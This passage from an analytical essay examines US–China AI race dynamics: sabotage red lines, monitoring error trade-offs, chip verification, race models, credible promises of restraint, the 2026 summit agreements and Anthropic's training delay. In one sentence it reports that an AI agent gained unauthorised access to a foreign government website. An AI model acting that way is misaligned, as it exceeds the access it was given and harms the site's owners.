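MAIM also gives states a reason to hide their progress. The state with the most advanced AI project is the most likely target of sabotage, so it gains by looking weaker than it is. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information for this purpose. A nuclear power, by contrast, wants its rivals to know that it can retaliate.

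### Where to draw the line

A red line is a limit that a state threatens to enforce. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis sets three tests for a red line: the rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, others must be able to detect the crossing, and both sides must understand where the line is. A red line against nuclear attack passes all three tests.

MAIM's supporters propose fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that this would be the last possible moment to react, because the systems that might produce a superintelligence would already be running. A developer can also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. It may even cross the line unintentionally, since a model built to write better software is also better at AI research. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and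 they often find ways to improve a model after training.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this objection. Even with access to the company's data and staff, METR could estimate the acceleration only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise, since laws often rely on words such as "reasonable" and people still obey them. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but think that a huge number of AI systems designing their successors without human help is specific enough.

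The point about timing depends on the projections being accurate, and a rival can start to respond only after it detects the research. A government that needs four months to notice the research and two more to respond would have six months to spare if the research took a year to produce superintelligence, but would be three months too late if it took three months.

The comparison with law is weaker. A court can apply a vague standard because it hears evidence about what happened, and both sides must accept its ruling. Vague threats to retaliate for cyberattacks on a power grid may work because everyone would notice a blackout. With automated research, rivals would be unsure what had happened as well as where the limit was.

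Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would make more precise limits possible. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. It would have to threaten other targets, such as data centres with no known link to dangerous research. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could enforce such a limit more easily, but it would block many harmless uses of AI.

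### False alarms and missed breakouts

Poor observation can lead a state to sabotage a harmless project or miss a threatening one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips, mistakes this for a bid for dominance, and sabotages the project, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the other, American spies overlook a new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

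Schelling found the same problem in systems that warn of missile attacks. To see the problem in AI, suppose a government gives each foreign project a suspicion score and sabotages those above a cut-off. Ordinary projects score 0 on average. Real breakouts average 1 if observation is poor and 3 if it is good. Scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Observation | Cut-off | Real breakouts missed | Ordinary projects sabotaged |
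|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Poor | −0.65 | 5% | 74% |
| Poor | 1.65 | 74% | 5% |
| Good | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| Good | 1.35 | 5% | 9% |

With poor observation, moving the cut-off for sabotage can reduce either missed breakouts or sabotage of harmless projects, but only by increasing the other. Better observation reduces both errors, and it makes an even larger difference when real breakouts are rare. Suppose that 5 projects in 100 are breakouts and the government is willing to miss only 5 per cent of them. It sabotages about 75 projects with poor observation, 70 of them harmless, and about 13 with good observation, 8 of them harmless.

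A frightened government acts on weaker evidence, as in Schelling's account of warning systems, and Arnold describes how this could end with each side trying to strike first. The two governments could prevent some of the resulting mistakes if they had a way to ask each other about suspicious activity and believed the answers.

Waiting for more evidence can also reduce both errors, but it uses up time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a country six months behind might take to catch up with the leader if both agreed to pause and it secretly resumed. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, it would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 after two years. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a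 year later.

Monitoring can deter cheating without being very reliable. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if it keeps the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1 if the other side catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32 per cent, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which in this example costs more than either country gains from the agreement. The payoffs are invented, but in general a government that expects its rival to weigh the risks needs much less monitoring than one that wants protection from a reckless rival.

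### What verification could add

Chip accounting is the simplest way to improve observation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register of chip factories, advanced chips and the data centres that use them. Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded request from a trusted computer and timing the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer.

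Tracking where chips are is the most mature of the main proposals for monitoring a rival's AI development. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built software that estimates the location of its chips, but customers could choose whether to install it. There is still no international register of chips, and knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing.

Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to fill that gap. A small security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, would record what the chip does and could block forbidden uses. It might confirm, for example, that no training run had exceeded an agreed size. It would be hard to make a device that both Washington and Beijing trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one designed by each side, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ.

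Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the devices in the factory. If they took apart one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, a 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000, and a 1 per cent chance if there were only ten. The method is therefore much better at detecting a large secret training project than at preventing theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

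Aarne and Petrie still described these guarantees as "a proposed technology" in 2025. Some parts exist, including open-source designs for security chips, but Aarne and Petrie expect the tamper-proof casing to need a new joint design. No international agreement yet relies on such a device, and older chips without one would remain in use for years.

Inspections that protect secrets are the least developed method. As Arnold notes, information that shows how close a rival is to superintelligence could also help the country spying on it get there first. The neutron measurements avoided this problem because they revealed one fact about a missile without showing how to build it. An AI inspection could similarly reveal only whether a company had broken a rule. This could work for a limit on computing power, which a device can count, but it is much harder for a limit on automated research, which has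 no agreed measure.

Better technology would not remove the security risk of openness. Gan's model counts only the money countries spend on monitoring, but Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check an agreement can endanger a country.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information can make a race more dangerous, although it otherwise seems helpful as long as it doesn't give away secrets.

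In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

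The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

An example from the third row shows why. Suppose one team has a capability of 2.5 and the other 2.3. If the first team knows only its own capability, it assumes it is probably well ahead and takes full precautions. If both capabilities are public, the second team drops all its precautions to try to win, giving it a score of 2.3. To stay ahead, the first must then cut its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 per cent. If the second team's capability had been 1.2, the first could have taken full precautions and still won.

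Information therefore helps when rivals are far apart in capability and harms when they are close. The harm usually outweighs the benefit if enmity is high. If enmity is lower and skill counts for less, as in the last row, public information can be safer than private. In every case, the teams do best when they don't know even their own capability, though no government could arrange that.

The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and finds that public information is then often safer than private. In one example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous only if a team with a score 0.2 higher wins at least about 77 per cent of the time. If luck matters more than that, public information is safer because close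 rivals gain less by cutting corners.

Luck may matter less as a technology gets closer to being built. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much more about what a bomb required, and the United States was spending heavily to build one first. Roussel and colleagues similarly suggest that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident frontrunner to race. Public information that helps early in an AI race could therefore become dangerous near its end.

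Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. The missile example is not fully convincing, because a mistaken fear of being behind can't explain most of the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning that it was ahead.

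AI companies also respond to news of each other's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In Ding's model, a company that warns the public about a dangerous capability may also reveal that it is ahead, which leads a rival to speed up. Adding a confidential channel for warnings makes this less likely. Even public warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the company's only motive is to prevent one.

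These models mostly concern how far a rival has progressed, but governments that have agreed to hold back need to know whether the rival is keeping its word. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no such agreement, so the result is not an argument against checking one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that would each stop if the other did, but learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own restraint to be noticed in time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they find that hiding new capabilities until their release also makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

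But faster detection doesn't always help. If each company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop, quick detection means each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Some improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely, though a large enough improvement makes it possible again.

The safest monitoring system would probably show whether each side is obeying a limit while revealing as little as possible about its progress. A device that confirms no training run has exceeded an agreed size comes close. Espionage does the opposite, because spies are most likely to report how advanced the rival's project is.

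### Tests that governments could run now

A government could measure how visible automated research is by running an experiment at a company in its own country. The company would let AI systems do nearly all its research in some months and much less in others. Analysts playing a foreign intelligence service would try to identify the automated months from satellite images, electricity use and chip purchases. A second group would also get reports from the chips, and a third could send inspectors. If the first group could do this within weeks and with few false alarms, Hendrycks and Khoja's red line would look usable. If even the inspectors took half a year, the case for Abecassis's earlier limits on chips and data centres would be much stronger.

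Tamper-proof devices need a different test, in which American and Chinese engineers try to break into each other's designs, since each side will trust a device only after failing to defeat it.

It is harder to test whether information about progress makes real governments more reckless. Researchers could repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment while varying what players know about their opponents' positions. If players took more risks when they could see the race was close, and fewer when they could see a wide gap, that would lend some support to Armstrong and colleagues' mechanism. Officials with experience of real crises would be better subjects than paid volunteers, though even they would know it was a game.

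## Whether promises of restraint can be believed

A government that could inspect every one of its rival's data centres today would still not know what the rival will do next year, so to hold back it has to believe a promise. Such a promise is hard to believe even if the race is an assurance game, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who has already decided to arm also gains if the other side holds back. A sincere government and a deceitful one will therefore both promise restraint, so the promise does not help anyone tell them apart.

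Game theorists call a promise of restraint cheap talk when a state loses nothing by making or breaking it. Schelling's remedies for empty threats, commitment and costly signals, can also support a promise, but the state then has to show that it is unwilling to exploit its rival's trust, rather than that it is willing to fight.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they spend resources up front that they can't recover, for example by moving an army to a border. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer a penalty only if they go back on their word, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing as long as they keep their word. But tying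 their hands makes war more likely, since a leader who has pledged to fight finds it hard to back down if the rival doesn't give way.

A state that promises restraint risks being unable to respond if its rival cheats. States therefore want a way out, which weakens the promise. Even the ABM Treaty let the United States or the Soviet Union withdraw on six months' notice, and in an AI race the leader might be only six months ahead.

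A sunk cost reassures a rival only if a government lying about its intentions would have been unwilling to bear it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under attack. An army needs such units mainly to invade, so withdrawing them was a large sacrifice only if Moscow was planning an attack. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats the Soviet concessions of those years as a leading example of costly reassurance.

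### Promises when power is shifting

Some promises are hard to believe even when both sides know each other's intentions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed that a country in decline may attack because its rising rival cannot commit to being generous later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner gets everything for both years, but the war leaves each side 10 worse off. The declining country has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so it expects 130 from war (70 per cent of 200, minus 10). Next year its chance will be only 20 per cent, and it would expect only 10 from a war over the remaining 100. Its rival can therefore offer it as little as 10 next year. Even if the declining country gets the whole 100 this year, peace is worth only 110 to it, so it attacks.

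Both countries could do better than by fighting. If the declining country received 100 this year and 40 next year, its rival would keep 60, which is more than the 50 it expects from war. But next year the rival could get away with handing over only 10, and both sides know it. A peaceful bargain would be possible if the declining country's chance of winning fell no lower than 40 per cent. In this example the size of the shift in power causes the war, since each country is equally hostile in both cases.

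Even a sincere American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would do little to reassure China, because a decisive advantage would be such a large shift in power. A pause creates the opposite problem, because the country that is behind may catch up during the pause and cannot prove in advance that it will stay in the agreement afterward.

Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side gains much by cheating on any single step and both want to keep the arrangement going. Two governments could, for example, agree to limit training runs for three months and renew the agreement only if both had complied. This could work while AI advances gradually. But if one secret step could bring a decisive advantage, the prospect of future cooperation would not be enough to prevent cheating.

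### Which acts would show restraint

Governments and companies could show restraint over AI in several ways. Some would cost a government that secretly meant to race almost nothing.

| Act | Cost to a government that secretly means to race | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring that humans must control AI | None | None |
| Opening an incident channel | Very low | None, since it can simply not answer |
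| Delaying a training run | Lost time, but less if other research continues | Days |
| Switching off chips | High only if it needs those chips for research | Hours or days |
| Letting a rival monitor chips | High, unless it has others hidden | Days, but the rival would notice |
| Admitting inspectors | High, if they can go where they like | Days, but the rival would notice |
| Destroying chips | High | Months or years |

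One advantage of monitoring and inspections is that a country that ends them warns other governments. North Korea expelled international inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear bomb almost four years later. Other governments had that time to stop it, although they failed. A country with a large stock of chips might need only months to gain a dangerous lead after expelling AI inspectors.

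AI's many uses make most of these signals less informative. Suppose that being believed is worth 30 units to a government, because its rival then holds back. For each 1 per cent of its AI chips that it switches off for a year, a sincere government loses 1 unit in business, while a government that plans to race loses 2.5 because it also loses research. The racing government would switch off at most 12 per cent of its chips to be believed, so switching off 20 per cent shows that a government is sincere.

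But the same chips can usually serve customers or do research. The racing government could switch off chips that serve customers and keep its research going, so it too would lose only 1 for each 1 per cent it switched off. It could then send any signal that a sincere government could, and observers couldn't use idle chips to tell the two apart. Gorbachev's signal was more informative because river-crossing units have few uses outside an invasion.

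Restraint in AI is also easy to reverse. Under the 1987 treaty that banned the SS-20, the superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, which would have taken years to replace. A company that delays a training run keeps its chips, its staff and everything it learns in the meantime. Even destroying chips becomes a weaker commitment as algorithms improve. The sealed security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose would come closest to binding a government to its promise, if both countries ever came to trust them.

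### What Washington and Beijing have promised

So far the US and Chinese governments have mostly just talked. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their agreement later that year on human control of nuclear weapons took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

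Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington wanted competition calm enough for trade. Beijing also wanted the United States to keep competition within "proper limits" and respect China's core interests, above all Taiwan. The summit created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", a category that appears to leave out AI and advanced chips.

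Over the summer, each side suspected the other of using AI safety as a trick. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. In September, prominent American AI executives called for tighter regulation. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. This is an example of Aumann's problem, because a rival that wants to get ahead has an incentive to tell others to slow down, so even sincere warnings look suspicious.

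Xi came to Washington later that month. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the talks on 24 September, reports him saying that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should not "guard against each other". The two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a way to report incidents. The American text, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, calls these a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text calls them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

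In the American text, "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not just for superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, though Beijing's own text used "AI". Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

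On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and that he expected them to do so, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could be useful, but they would not oblige anybody to delay a model that failed the tests. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

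Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the American government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

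The next day Bessent was more specific, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said the two sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first promise would require human involvement whenever an AI system chose a target, but under the second, one human could approve an operation and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines.

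China has not publicly confirmed either version. The fullest Chinese account is Yang and Wang's (2026) *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), published by the state news agency Xinhua. It reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

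If Bessent's account is right, the promise is fairly believable, because few governments want their forces to start a war without them. For the same reason, it is a poor signal of restraint in the wider race. A government racing to build a superintelligence could keep the promise without slowing down. Requiring human approval would become a serious disadvantage only if AI made war much faster, and that is when either side would be most tempted to break the promise.

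### What a hotline can and cannot do

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the September measures as confidence-building measures. These are non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to lead to war. Lonergan doesn't consider them arms control, because they do not limit AI development, change the balance of power or provide for verification or enforcement. Schelling and Halperin defined arms control broadly enough to include a hotline, but Lonergan's narrower usage is helpful here because it separates what the two governments have agreed to tell each other from what they have agreed not to do. So far, they have agreed to very little restraint.

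The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline, a pair of teleprinters that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken about half a day to arrive. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship by mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards it, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

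Johnson gave up nothing by sending his message, but Soviet forces in the area could compare it with what the aircraft did. The two countries also shared an interest in avoiding a misunderstanding. Cheap talk can work under these conditions, which are more common in an accident than in an arms race. In a 1971 agreement, the superpowers promised to notify each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion and of some missile launches. An article in Lawfare suggests using both agreements as models for AI, but warns that measures designed only for current models would be out of date within months.

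An AI incident channel could help with cases like one in June 2026, when, ChinaTechNews reports, an AI agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have suspected an American cyberattack. Suppose Beijing thought an attack and an accident equally likely, and believed that Washington would report an accident 90 per cent of the time but would also claim an accident after 60 per cent of real attacks. Washington's claim would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50 to 40 per cent. If Washington also sent records that it could fake after only 10 per cent of attacks, the estimate would fall to 10 per cent. An incident channel is therefore much more useful if the two sides agree in advance what evidence to send.

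China may also choose not to answer a crisis call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) examines why Beijing ignores Washington's hotline. The title refers to a common Chinese objection, that a speeding driver with a seatbelt may feel free to keep speeding. Beijing would prefer American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast, and fears that better crisis communication would make it safer for them to come close. An AI channel might meet less resistance, because both countries' systems can cause accidents anywhere.

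The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives other reasons for caution about Cold War precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union made many of their agreements while relations were improving, their arsenals were roughly equal and both wanted to spend less. None of these conditions fits the United States and China very well. However, Washington and Moscow set up the hotline soon after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Rivals apparently need much less trust to talk about accidents than to limit their weapons.

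In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao argues that confidence-building over AI requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma. Taken strictly, this would make such measures impossible when they are most needed, since their purpose is to make the dilemma less dangerous. The 1963 hotline suggests that countries can adopt small measures before they move beyond the dilemma, though these may not lead to anything larger.

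### One company's delay

The clearest act of restraint in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as intended). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

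In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay of at least 42 days as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. One would expect a small effect when the company's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped.

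The training delay is a moderately informative signal, even if it barely changes the outcome. Anthropic loses time in a close race, but better security also protects its models from theft, and a reputation for caution may attract staff and customers. A company that cared mainly about winning might have made a similar choice if it thought its security was poor. Stopping general releases looks like a bigger sacrifice because Anthropic gives up sales, although it can still use the unreleased models itself.

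The 14-day rule constrains Anthropic slightly, because breaking such a precise public promise would be embarrassing. But Anthropic has called the rule an experiment, which makes it easier to abandon, and outsiders can't see when a company starts using a model for research. An independent evaluator with access to company data, as METR had in the autumn, could check whether Anthropic follows the rule and make the promise more believable.

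In an assurance game, a conditional promise such as "we will stop for six months if you do" would be more useful than a delay by one company. American companies have a legal reason to avoid such promises, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors much more than decisions a company makes alone. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). If the suit succeeds, executives will have good reason to avoid even saying publicly that they would slow down if others did.

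Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work could proceed without one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test results, but they would probably want explicit permission before agreeing to delay products, because such an agreement is closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

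Anthropic, a leading developer, has given up time because of safety concerns, which makes its warnings somewhat harder for Beijing to dismiss as propaganda. But Beijing can learn little about American policy from the delay, because the White House did not order it and Anthropic cannot stop OpenAI or Google. Amodei has also argued that the United States should prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, so a suspicious Chinese official could see the delay as preparation for a longer race.

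A firm's restraint becomes a signal from its government only if the government adopts it as policy. Washington could require every American developer to observe the same waiting period and let outside evaluators check compliance. The United States would give up time in the race, and a company that ignored the rule would face a penalty. China could impose such a rule on its companies more easily, but foreigners would have more trouble detecting secret exceptions made by the government.

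### Evidence that would change the picture

The Miami summit offers a simple test. If both governments publish the same sentence on military decisions, in English and Chinese, they will at least have confirmed that they made the same promise. A shared list of reportable incidents would be better evidence that they intend to use the channel. They could then practise with invented incidents to see how long each side takes to answer and whether it sends records the other can check.

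The first real report will be more revealing, especially if it embarrasses the sender. A government that admits, before the victim has noticed, that one of its systems broke into a foreign network gives up prestige and perhaps technical information, which a deceitful government would rarely do. If a government stayed silent about an incident that later became public, that would be strong evidence that the channel was only for show.

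To test restraint in the race itself, each country could name a data centre that it uses for AI research, let the other monitor the chips there, and stop training at that site for three months. Rising electricity use and chip purchases at other sites might reveal that the work had moved. If it hadn't moved, the two sides could extend the halt to more sites, as in Schelling's small steps.

It will be clear by January whether Anthropic has kept its promise to delay training. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before then and Anthropic still waits, the delay will have put it at a greater disadvantage than it expected, and outsiders will have more reason to believe its next promise. Starting early would make any company's offer to slow down harder to believe.

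## Whether decision-makers behave as the theory assumes

Threats, promises and signals restrain a rival only if its leaders interpret them roughly as intended. The arguments for mutual sabotage, for racing and for restraint all depend on governments weighing the consequences of their choices and forming reasonable views of each other. If Cold War leaders did not behave this way, and luck prevented nuclear war, then deterrence theory was wrong about the Cold War and is of little use for understanding an AI arms race.

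### Two close calls

In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy blockaded the island, and Nikita Khrushchev soon agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

Deterrence theory explains the end of the Cuban missile crisis well, because both leaders feared a war and made concessions to avoid it, but it explains the beginning less well. Kennedy warned Moscow in September 1962 not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, but Khrushchev had decided to send them months earlier. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and offset America's large lead in long-range missiles, so the American strength that was supposed to deter Moscow had helped provoke it.

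Some of the greatest dangers were outside the leaders' control. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Schelling expected risks like this in his account of threats that leave something to chance. He thought they would put pressure on leaders to settle, but the torpedo couldn't have that effect on Kennedy because he didn't know about it.

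Kennedy had time to think during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence analyst Peter W. Singer notes that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dealt with the false alarm of 1983, had only minutes to judge whether it was real. His screen showed five American missiles, but his technicians couldn't find them on radar, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Petrov also wondered why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. This was sound reasoning under deterrence theory, because an attacker facing a large Soviet arsenal would need to destroy as much of it as possible at once. But a different officer might have relayed the alarm to his superiors. They would then have had to decide what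 to do, so nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war.

### The psychological critique

Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made the best-known case against the theory's picture of leaders in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). They argued that leaders interpret evidence according to what they expect and what they need to believe. A government with urgent reasons to act, such as unrest at home, may persuade itself that its rival won't resist. In 1982, for example, Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands believing that Britain would not fight to retake them.

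Stronger threats may not solve this problem. A leader who is determined to act can dismiss them as bluffs, while a frightened leader may see them as preparations for an attack. In an AI race, a president who has promised voters victory would have a motive to dismiss Chinese warnings of sabotage. Jervis also found that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centrally planned than it is, so Beijing could mistake an American company's training run for part of a government plan.

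In 1989 the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected that studies of crises mostly look at cases in which deterrence has already failed. Suppose that threats stop 95 of 100 governments that are considering an attack. A researcher who studies only the five attacks may find serious misjudgement in every one. The psychological critique therefore explains how deterrence fails but not how often. Its supporters can reply that peace doesn't prove that deterrence worked, because the other side may never have wanted to attack.

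### Deterrence or luck

The historian John Lewis Gaddis and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz credited nuclear weapons with helping to keep the peace between the superpowers. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war.

The historical record can't settle this dispute. Rival powers have had nuclear weapons since the first Soviet test in 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. Here is how likely that outcome would be at different levels of risk, if the risk were the same every year.

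| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record of 77 years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year. But that record is only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, a nuclear war within that period was slightly more likely than not. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without nuclear war. It is weaker still if a nuclear war would have left few people to study it.

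Deterrence and luck may both have helped prevent nuclear war. Fear of retaliation gave leaders a reason to avoid it, and luck helped when they lost control of events. The two close calls are stronger evidence for the theory's advice to build forces that don't have to be launched quickly than for its assumption that leaders read each other correctly.

### AI models as national leaders

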